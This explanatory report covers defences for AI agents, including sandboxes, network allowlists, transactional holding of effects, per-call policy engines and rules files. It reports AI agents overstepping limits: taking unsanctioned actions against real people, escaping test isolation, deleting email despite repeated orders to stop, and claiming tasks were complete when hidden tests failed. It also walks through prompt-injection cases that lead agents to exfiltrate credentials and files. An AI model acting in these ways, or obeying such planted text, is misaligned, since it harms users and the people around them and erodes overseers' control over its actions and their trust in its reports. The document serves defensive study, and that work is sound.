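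Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers, which give the agent access to other programs, out of the virtual machine. Some of them had to reach databases on the host, and the servers were hard to audit inside the virtual machine. They now run like any other software on the user's computer, so the virtual machine does not confine them, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

### When a boundary holds

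The main argument for environment controls is that a boundary outside the model should hold regardless of what the agent intends. An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why such a boundary is valuable. A researcher tricked an employee into running a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 attempts.

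Anthropic's defences in the model are built around the user's intent, but in this exercise the harmful instruction came from the user, an employee who had been fooled into running the prompt. Anthropic concludes that only environment controls would have stopped the upload, either a network limit to block it or a file limit to keep the agent from reading the credentials. The exercise did not test those controls, and their effect would depend on their settings. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files outside the workspace by default, so unless somebody had blocked access to the credentials folder, the network limit would have been the only protection. The proxy can also ask the user to confirm a new domain, and the employee might well have agreed.

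In another case, data was leaked even though the boundary worked as designed. Cowork needs Anthropic's API, so that domain was on its allowlist. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that API. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

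Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function that the agent can reach through it. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. This proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

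The same lesson applies to services inside a company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in supposedly isolated tests reached the internet in July 2026 by exploiting an internal package service that their sandboxes were permitted to use. This is a counterexample to the strong claim that a boundary holds regardless of how the agent behaves. Enforcing a boundary does not require knowing what the agent intends, but a persistent agent is more likely to find a flaw in it than one that stops at the first refusal. Anthropic also reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions.

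A boundary also protects only the side where someone has built it. In its July 2026 cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) isolated the host side, in Prasakis's terms, but deliberately left the network side open to the internet to measure what the models could do at their most capable. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including the attempted supply-chain attack, which failed because a human maintainer rejected the code. No agent broke out of the virtual machines that protected AISI's other systems.

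AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October 2026, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

AISI left the network open deliberately, whereas Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had network access because they were misconfigured. Anthropic has found four incidents in which Claude used that access to break into real systems, and believes that none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Probes like those that Davidovich and colleagues run before each task check for this mistake directly by trying to reach forbidden addresses from inside the sandbox.

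A control can also fail if it takes effect too late. Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities in which code from a project folder could run before the user had decided whether to trust that folder. Claude Code was reading the project's settings during start-up, before asking the user. It now reads them only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

In these cases at Anthropic, established components such as gVisor and the hypervisors held, but the parts the company built around them failed. A small firm that sets up its own sandbox can expect the same weak points, namely the proxy, the allowlist and the start-up code.

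### What isolation costs

Many people who could run their coding agents in a sandbox do not. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those ran them in a sandbox. Barriers included difficult installation, having to set up tools and logins again, and awkward file sharing. Prasakis found respondents through his own network, a start-up community and university forums, and treats the result as an informal signal, not an estimate for all users.

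Isolation also reduces what an agent can do. Davidovich and colleagues measured this with 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three conditions: unrestricted, without administrator rights, and with all the restrictions described above.

Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the full restrictions. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost per task rose by 21%. Small differences between agents mean little because there were only three attempts per task.

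Seven tasks were impossible under the full restrictions, because they required something that the rules prohibited. Averaged over all 12 agents, the other 82 tasks gave these results:

| Outcome, share of runs | Unrestricted | No administrator rights | Full restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
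| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The network allowlist, the read-only folders and the remaining privilege limits together account for the other 1.8. On these tasks, a firm that already denied its agent administrator rights would have lost little more completed work by adding the other controls.

The agents rarely gave up when they were blocked. In a closer study of two tasks, with 100 runs of one agent per condition, the median cost roughly tripled. Almost all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent could not download it.

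The losses were also predictable. The team first ran the benchmark's own reference solutions under the full restrictions. The agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks where these solutions still worked, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution. A firm could run a similar check by trying a known method for each job inside the planned sandbox before giving the job to an agent. The study measured only how much the restrictions reduced success, not how much harm they would prevent, and its tasks were technical, so the percentages do not carry over to office work.

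A sealed virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the company's own security team. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears in that software as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. Administrators can retrieve logs of what happened inside, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

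The most basic limitation of environment controls is that they cannot distinguish good and bad uses of the same access. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleanup command that deletes many files inside the permitted workspace. A sandbox would not stop it, because the agent is allowed to delete files there. The environment can, however, make the deletion reversible.

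### Snapshots, staged writes and transactions

The simplest reversible environment takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the files, before the agent starts. If the work goes wrong, the user restores the copy. A staged write keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files until somebody accepts them. *Sandlock*, for example, can capture a program's file changes and show a preview before the user commits or discards them.

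Neither technique can recall an email. Cordon therefore treats a whole task as a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. It works in four steps:

1. The agent's file changes go to a shadow copy. The agent sees its own changes when it reads the files again, but nobody else does.
2. Messages and other external actions go to an outbox and wait there.
3. The system records which results the agent used to produce each later file or message.
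4. At the end of the task, the system checks everything together. It then either applies the changes and releases the outbox, or discards both.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for accepting a task T as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

The system may commit a task only if the task matches the user's current intent, stays within the agent's authority and complies with the policy in force. The system must also not have released any external effects yet, and it must still be able to undo every write and deletion.

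The holding area is an environment control because it delays every external effect. The check at the end is a policy rule, and the delay means it can use more information. For example, an agent might read a log containing a secret key, summarise the log and post the summary to a chat channel. Each call looks normal on its own, but the record from step 3 links the secret to the message before anybody receives it.

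Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all of them, whereas Cordon blocked it every time before it took effect. Imitations of nine existing kinds of defence stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. The comparison favours Cordon, because the team built the workflows around risks that emerge over several steps and tested each of the nine defences on only five. Cordon must also reject tools whose effects it cannot describe, or else record that they have crossed its boundary.

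*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether the system can undo or delay them. An effect that can be undone, such as a refundable hotel booking, happens immediately, and the system cancels it if the task fails. Local file changes wait until the commit. Emails and bank transfers also wait, because nothing can reverse them, and the agent receives a notice that its request is queued.

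The team tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent because the task around them had failed or been abandoned, for reasons such as a tool error, a timeout or outdated information.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Undoing earlier steps after a failure | 400 |
| Returning to a saved state and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

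Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have been sent. Two older transaction methods also prevented every wrong email, but they required more code for each tool. The last row of the table shows how much depends on a person labelling each tool correctly. "Wrongly sent" here refers to emails from failed tasks, not to malicious content. If an injected task finishes without errors, Atomix releases its emails unless the firm adds its own check. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen, since the second may fail after the first has taken effect.

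Holding a change also lets a system compare what somebody approved with what actually happened. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that marks an invoice as paid in a database. The application has approved only that change, but a database rule automatically creates a notification whenever an invoice changes. The paper's system, EffectMatch, runs the command in a private transaction, lists every resulting change and detects the unapproved notification. It then reverses both changes and stops the steps that depend on them. On 206 business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every correct execution and prevented every incorrect commit that the team tested.

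A payment through a bank's interface cannot be held open for inspection in this way. If the bank accepts a payment but its reply is lost, an agent that simply retries may pay twice. EffectMatch records such an outcome as indeterminate and halts automatic continuation.

### The firm's agent

The agent that handles the firm's mail and invoices does not need a shell, local files or general web access. The owner can run its harness in a container that connects only to the model provider, the mail server, the supplier records and the bank. Since the agent does not run code it writes, what it can reach depends more on its credentials than on how strong the container is. The mail and bank credentials belong in a proxy outside the container.

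The owner revokes the agent's access by cancelling the mail credential. If messages wait in an outbox, the outbox has to send them with that same credential. Otherwise a message the agent wrote before the revocation could still go out.

The daily top-up of the payment account enforces the cap only if the account has no overdraft and refunds and customers' payments go to a different account. The owner should also check what else the bank credential permits. If it permits raising limits or moving money in from other accounts, an agent that can reach the bank can do those things too.

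A delay makes some mistakes recoverable, since a draft is harmless until somebody sends it. The firm could hold outgoing messages for half an hour and payments until the end of the afternoon, so that the owner can cancel any that look wrong. If the bank's reply doesn't arrive, the harness should check whether the payment went through before trying again.

Leaks of private data are much harder to prevent through environment design. A reply to a supplier and an email containing an employee's salary use the same server, credential and function. The environment can rule out the leak only by removing the agent's access to private data or its ability to send email. The owner could give the agent a separate mailbox for invoices, with no payroll messages in it, although a colleague might still forward one there by mistake. Or the owner could remove the tool that sends mail, keep the one that saves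 drafts, and send every reply personally. If the agent needs to read private mail and also write to outsiders, the firm needs a control that checks each message and its recipient.

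## Policy rules checked in code at each tool call

A policy rule can do what the environment cannot, because it applies to one call at a time and can refer to the recipient, the amount or what the agent did earlier. The software that applies such rules is a policy engine. It sits between the agent and its tools and handles each call in four steps:

1. It intercepts the request before the tool runs.
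2. It reads the tool's name and arguments, and looks up any recorded state that the rules mention, such as today's total.
3. It evaluates the rules.
4. It allows the call, denies it or escalates it to a person.

The firm's payment rules fit in a few lines. They enforce the daily cap of €2,000 and require the owner's consent for any payment above €500.

```
on pay_invoice(payee, account, amount):
    if amount <= 0:                    deny
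    if spent_today + amount > 2000:    deny
    spent_today = spent_today + amount
    if amount > 500:                   escalate to the owner
    else:                              allow
```

Suppose the agent proposes three payments on a day when it has spent nothing so far:

| Payment | Total if paid | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| €480 to the printing company | €480 | Allow | €480 |
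| €1,300 to the landlord | €1,780 | Escalate, and the owner consents | €1,780 |
| €300 to a courier | €2,080 | Deny | €1,780 |

The cap comes before the escalation so that the owner never has to consider a payment that could not go through. The engine adds the amount to the total before the owner answers, and subtracts it if the owner refuses. It must also check and update the total in one uninterrupted step, or two simultaneous calls could both pass against the same old total. The first line is needed because a negative amount would lower the total.

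Designers also have to decide whether a tool call goes through when the engine fails. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* allow the call if their own code crashes, which avoids blocking legitimate work. A payment cap should block the call instead, because otherwise a crash could let through a payment above the cap.

These checks are rarely too slow to use. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), evaluating a rule's conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a coding agent's run.

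### Rules on a single call

AgentSpec is a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a proposed money transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the model re-examine its plan, though the outcome of re-examination again depends on a model. AgentSpec guarantees the response whenever the trigger and the check are both met, but calls that no rule covers run without intervention.

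Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result shows that the language can express such rules, but not that people writing rules would anticipate new hazards.

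*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default and blocks every call that no rule allows. A single list of permissions for all tasks would allow more than most of them need, so a model drafts a list for each task. It works from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. For the printing invoice, the list might allow a mail search and one payment to the printing company.

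As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the list. A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can be true, then compares the set of calls A(P) that the current policy allows with the set A(P′) that the proposed one would allow:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change that only removes permissions takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval. This guarantees that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval, even if a prompt injection manipulates the model that drafts the changes.

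On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent did its tasks about as well as it did without Progent. However, they automatically approved every expansion in this test to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% does not measure the guarantee. When the first list stayed fixed throughout the task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, so that list provided most of the protection. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

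Progent does not prevent attacks that use only the permissions the task requires. For example, planted text might lead the agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

### Rules on what happened earlier

The same call can be harmless at one moment and harmful at the next. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with a coding agent that may upload status reports to an outside site but must not upload the company's inventory:

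1. The agent uploads a report. Tether allows this because the file is public.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but the report now carries the inventory's label, "sensitive".
3. The agent repeats the upload command from step 1, word for word. Tether denies it.

Tether runs a shell command on a temporary layer over the file system rather than trying to predict what the command will do. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds any network traffic at a proxy. It then translates these records into simple actions, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

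Each file r has a label σ(r), and T is the label of everything the agent has read so far. When the agent reads r, T becomes T ⊔ σ(r), the least restrictive label that covers both. The agent may upload r to an outside site only if T ⊔ σ(r) is public.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved seven properties for runs of any length. One is that data labelled secret never reaches the agent's context. The proofs cover the simple actions, not the operating system. If the translation misses some way of moving data, the data can still get out even though the proof remains valid. The team found such gaps by having another model attack the system, and the success rate in those tests fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

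On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Because these were replays, it is unknown how many tasks a live agent would fail to complete because of wrongful blocks. The figures are also somewhat favourable, because the team had refined the rules on recordings from the same benchmarks. Where attacks are rare, most blocks would be false alarms. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 48 blocked runs would be an attack.

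The team also gave the recordings to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews the calls. The model caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's rules added to its instructions, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, but it did not apply the rules consistently.

Tether does not model databases or background processes, although it can block them entirely. It also cannot detect actions that are harmful only because of their content, such as a malicious change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judging content in this way, which no formal monitor can do.

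Other policy languages keep less history. Cedar, a general language for access rules, evaluates each request separately. Dogwood, which Amazon introduced in August 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls but does not attach lasting labels to files.

### Rules on where data came from

A payment to a fraudster can stay within the cap and look just like a legitimate one, except that the account number came from an email and not from the firm's supplier records.

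CaMeL, a 2025 system, builds this distinction into the agent. According to *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), CaMeL derives a plan from the user's request and runs it in a restricted interpreter that tracks where each value came from. For the printing invoice, the plan would be to find the invoice, read the amount and the account number, and pay. Text in the invoice could supply values for these steps but could not add a step, such as forwarding the last ten messages. A rule could also block any account number that came from an email.

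CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot change which steps the program takes. It does not guarantee that the data is true, so the agent would still pay the wrong account if the supplier records were wrong. CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, and agents would fail some of the other 23% even without a defence. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL does reduce useful work and requires changes to the agent's internal design.

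A monitor outside the agent can apply a narrower rule of the same kind. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* compares two rules on AgentDojo's recorded banking runs. One flags every transfer that was not approved beforehand, and the other flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in the user's account data.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
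|---|---|---|
| Transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The drop in the last column is from 11 runs to 6, out of only 25 harmless runs. The pattern was the same in a larger set of 700 harmless runs from many models, where the second rule cleared 75 runs that the first had flagged. The recordings contained no approvals, so the first rule in effect flagged every transfer.

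The second rule depends on an accurate record of known payees. When the researchers planted text that made the attacker's account look like an existing entry, 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged passed. They fixed this by counting a payee as known only if the name or number came back from a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted texts worked after that, and the rates in the table did not change. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still get past the rule.

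The firm can add this kind of rule to the engine as one more line. The rule compares the account number in the payment with the one in the supplier records, which the agent can read but not change, and escalates the payment if they differ. Payments to a new supplier, or to an existing one with new bank details, therefore always go to the owner.

### Checks that raised task success

Rules usually reduce the amount of useful work an agent completes, but *Reason Less, Verify More* describes a case in which they increased it. The agent handled customer service for a simulated airline in the τ²-bench benchmark. The airline's policy forbids certain changes to bookings, but the tools carry out any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a ticket against policy, no error appears and the agent may report success. Of the failures observed with GPT-4o mini, a small model, 78% were silent in this way.

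The researchers added four checks. Each compares a proposed change with the database and one rule of the policy, and returns a reason if it rejects the change. With these checks, the share of successful attempts rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second round with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

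Success rose because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. A forbidden change makes that state wrong, but if the check rejects the call, the agent can still find a permitted solution. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the check and in at most one of 16 without it, because the check relied on the database rather than the customer's claims.

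The checks were not equally good. The team compared each rejection with the correct solution to the task, for the four checks and a fifth that it had considered:

| Check | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Is this booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 100% |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 78% |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 5% |
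| Does the change respect basic-economy rules? (not used in the main test) | 18 | 83% |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 100% |

The cancellation check accounts for nearly all of the gain. The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. An operator can find a faulty rule like this only by comparing its decisions with correct ones.

The checks did not help where the tools already enforced the policy. In a simulated shop whose tools reject forbidden changes, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 attempts with the checks and 40 without them, largely because a mistake in one check blocked corrected retries. On another benchmark, where bad calls mostly return errors, the check never blocked a call in 200 tasks. Even with the checks, the agent failed all five attempts at one airline task, where it kept running into the same rejection.

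The four checks also helped GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, raising its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. That test was small, and nobody has repeated it. The researchers also wrote the checks and measured them on the same tasks, and they did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

### Harm spread over several acceptable calls

The payment rules have a gap. If the agent pays one supplier €450 three times in a day, the supplier receives €1,350 without the owner having to consent, because each payment is below €500 and the total is below the cap.

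Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, studied this problem on a simulated stock exchange. Other traders can see the orders that are waiting on an exchange, and a large number of waiting buy orders tends to push the price up. A trader can exploit this by displaying orders that it means to cancel. The simulator can apply two kinds of limit:

- Per-order limits reject any single order larger than twice the quantity that others typically offer at the best price. They also reject orders at a third price level, and orders that would trade against the agent's own.
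- An aggregate cap applies the same size limit to all of the agent's waiting orders on one side of the market, added together.

The team wrote a script that places six orders of ten lots (units of trading) instead of one order of 60. It then trades a little on the other side of the market and cancels whatever is left. They ran it on 40 simulated price paths, with a detector that checks the combined size of the orders.

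| Limits in force | Runs the detector flagged | Average result for the script |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 40 | +22 |
| Per-order limits | 40 of 40 | +22 |
| Per-order limits and aggregate cap | 0 of 40 | −26 |

The results are in units of one price step on one lot. The per-order limits made no difference, while the aggregate cap turned the script's gain into a loss.

The zero in the last row results from the cap and doesn't measure the detector's accuracy. The cap holds the total to at most m times the typical quantity, and the detector responds only at k times that quantity. With m = 2 and k = 3, no total that passes the cap can trigger the detector. A firm that counts alerts behind a strict gate can therefore see none, whatever its agent tries to do.

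The cap was less effective when a search program chose the order sizes and timing and the price responded in other ways. In a stress test with a strong price response, it cut the program's gain from 9.8 to 6.1. With a response fitted to Microsoft's shares, it cut the gain only from 2.8 to 2.7. Halving the cap cut that gain to 1.4 but also hurt honest traders. A scripted buyer completed 20 percentage points less of its order, and two large market makers, which earn money by offering to buy and sell at the same time, could hardly trade. The original cap left most of the honest scripts unaffected, although one market maker lost 31% of its volume.

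Nandi and colleagues also ran two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as traders with legitimate tasks. Neither attempted anything like the script. The only alerts came from agents trading against their own orders, which Sonnet did in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without limits or a reminder about conduct. The limits prevented this entirely, but Sonnet completed about 15% less two-sided trading under them. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the rule on price levels and nine broke the aggregate cap. Most of the lost trading therefore came from the price-level rule, which had nothing to do with split orders.

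The firm can close the gap in its own rule by applying the €500 threshold to the total paid to each supplier per day. The second €450 payment would then go to the owner for review.

### What a rule can express

An engine can test only what appears in the call or in its own records, such as amounts and account numbers. Neither shows whether data is private, so the rule has to rely on a substitute, such as the folder that a text came from. The substitute will let some private data out, such as a salary mentioned in an ordinary email with no private label. It will also block harmless replies after a search result includes a single payroll message. Similarly, broad searches that opened secret files caused 17 of Tether's 74 false blocks, whether or not the agent used what was in them.

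A general shell tool makes this gap much wider because its only argument is a command string, which may start a program whose effects depend on other files.

One remedy is to replace the shell with typed tools, which have a fixed purpose and named arguments. The firm's payment tool, for example, can only make payments. But even a typed email tool accepts free text in the body. Coding agents usually need a shell, so Tether checks a command's effects instead of its wording. Amazon's Strands Box instead provides its own restricted shell, which cannot run arbitrary Linux programs. This is one reason Sistla and colleagues could not test it on their benchmarks.

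A call can also satisfy every rule about tools and sources and still be wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a maintenance agent that reports three remaining cycles of life for a healthy machine. The agent is allowed to use that tool, and the number did not come from an untrusted text, but acting on it would be expensive. Their system, ConfGuard, also uses a fact that an attacker can't change: a machine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. On simulated engine data, this cut what a hidden attack could achieve against healthy engines by about 90%, and the system escalated 2.7% of the clean readings. It did not stop injections that changed other parts of the work order.

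The firm could similarly let the agent pay an invoice only if the amount matches a staff member's order. This rule would block a false invoice from a real supplier, even one with the right account number.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Somebody has to think of a harm before a rule can prevent it. Wang and colleagues tested how well a model does this by having OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a tenth of the risky cases in their coding test. The rules caught 87% of the remaining cases. Some misses came from rules that protected the files named in the examples but not similar ones. In a driving test, a rule meant to limit speed in fog or rain applied only to the fast lane. Other rules were too broad, such as one that banned a robot from pouring anything, which would stop it from watering a plant.

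Attackers can look for these gaps deliberately. TradeGauntlet's search program tested trading patterns against the exchange's conduct rules, and the rules flagged none of the 2,400 sessions that used the patterns the program selected. A classifier trained on similar patterns flagged all of them, but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest market maker.

Default denial, as in Progent, makes a gap in the policy less dangerous, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave for listing permissions, but it does not prevent harm done through permitted calls. On a second benchmark, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded against Progent. Most of these used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

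Denying calls by default also requires writing many more permissions, and a model can help by drafting them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a poisoned tool result could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver check addresses this by flagging every update that expands permissions so that a person can approve or reject it. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions. An attacker still gains the permission if the person approves a bad expansion, and ordinary users may judge these requests less well than the researchers' reviewers did.

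With Tether, a person can check the aims of a policy instead of each rule. A model drafted and revised the 24 rules, and the Lean proofs checked them against the seven properties, which are much shorter. The proofs cannot reveal a harm that none of the properties covers, but the approach still saves a lot of work. Sistla and colleagues report that practical rules for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years to develop.

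The firm can test draft rules before relying on them. The owner could run them on last month's messages and payments and review each one the rules would have blocked. This would quickly expose a rule as poor as the airline's baggage check, as long as last month included the kind of case the rule gets wrong.

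## Specifications and who writes them

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages without asking. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts, including a screenshot in which she orders the agent three times in three minutes to stop while it keeps issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. She killed all the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

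The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context, so the agent's software condensed the earlier conversation, a step called compaction, and left out her instruction. Gizmodo reported that the agent later said it remembered the instruction and had "violated" it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, since a model can produce such an answer from whatever is in its context when asked.

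Whatever the cause, her instruction was a specification, and only the agent's reading of it protected her mail. Her orders to stop were also text for the model to interpret. The firm's owner would have the same problem if revoking access meant writing "stop" to the agent. Cancelling the mail credential works even if the agent has forgotten its instructions.

### Five forms of specification

Specifications differ in who writes them and in whether anything other than the agent checks the work against them.

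| Form | Author | Example for the firm | Check outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task request | The user | "Pay the printing company's invoice" | None, unless the user inspects the result |
| Approved plan | The agent drafts it, and the user revises and approves it | A list of the invoices to pay this week | The user checks the plan, but not necessarily the work |
| Rules file | The firm or team | Standing instructions on spending and private data | None, unless somebody turns its lines into code |
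| Formal statement | A person or a model | "Every payment matches a due invoice" | A program can compare the work with it |
| Conduct document | The model's developer | "Do not undermine human oversight" | None from the document itself during a task |

Developers write conduct documents that apply to all of a model's users. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduced one that the company uses in training. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, in the sense of not undermining appropriate human oversight. Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had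 not yet used it in training. Although a conduct document cannot stop a tool call, it can influence how a model treats every other specification.

### What a rules file changes

Teams often treat a rules file in a repository as a control on the agents that read it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Claude Code worked on 20 small repositories and the others on 12. Each agent worked with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length but with no checkable rules. Hidden tests then measured whether the finished program did what the task described.

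| Agent | Hidden tests passed, no file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

One line in the file caused Codex CLI's fall. It stated that any part of a program that a caller might retry, such as a payment call, must require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the program recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Under two other lines, agents had to implement exactly what the task asks and choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI required the key in places where the task had not mentioned one, and the hidden tests failed because they never send a key. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI passed the tests it had written for itself and reported the task complete,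 although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

Dhuri, who wrote both the rules file and the hidden tests, had not planned the conflict between the file's lines and considers Codex CLI's reading defensible. A better-worded file might have done no harm. But the other three agents read the same words differently, so whoever writes a rules file cannot know its effect without trying it on the agent in question. The experiment could not show whether the file prevents bugs, because the agents wrote none of the kinds Dhuri looked for, with or without it.

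The study also gave three of the agents a reason to break a rule. Some tasks included a forbidden route to a service, a destructive administrator command, or a planted instruction to send away an access token. Dhuri put a gate in front of the service to block any request on a fixed list. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode. The gate blocked every one, which was certain in advance because its list contained exactly these requests.

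Dhuri had planned to repeat the runs without the gate to see how well the rules file worked alone. Because of a script error, every run with the rules file and every run with no file took place behind the gate. Only agents with the neutral file ran without the gate, and their forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The rules file's effect at these boundaries therefore remains untested, though it may have had some effect on OpenCode. Without a file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs. With the rules file, which forbade using such credentials, it tried in one of five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt.

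Other studies provide strong evidence that written instructions influence agents. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot study by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, never went beyond the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope. Without that statement, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. For the firm, one sentence such as "do not pay or promise anything while chasing a delivery" could prevent much overreach.

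The same obedience causes trouble when a file is out of date. Xu and Wu, whose work Dhuri summarises, gave Claude Code and Codex CLI instructions that contradicted the existing code. The agents followed the outdated file about nine times in ten. Adding one corrective sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Turning the lines of a file into checks outside the model improves compliance further. Dhuri reports 88.3% compliance with ContextCov, a system that does this, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were in a prompt.

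### The case for reviewing the specification

Some researchers want people to concentrate on the specification and leave the work to machines. They argue that people cannot read everything agents produce, that a specification is shorter than the work, and that software can check the work against the specification.

In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Code a 926-word specification of a coding agent, and it wrote that agent as a single Python program. He then gave the new agent the same specification, and it wrote a working version of itself. Monperrus concludes that code is disposable and that reviewers should audit the specification, which an engineer can read in under five minutes.

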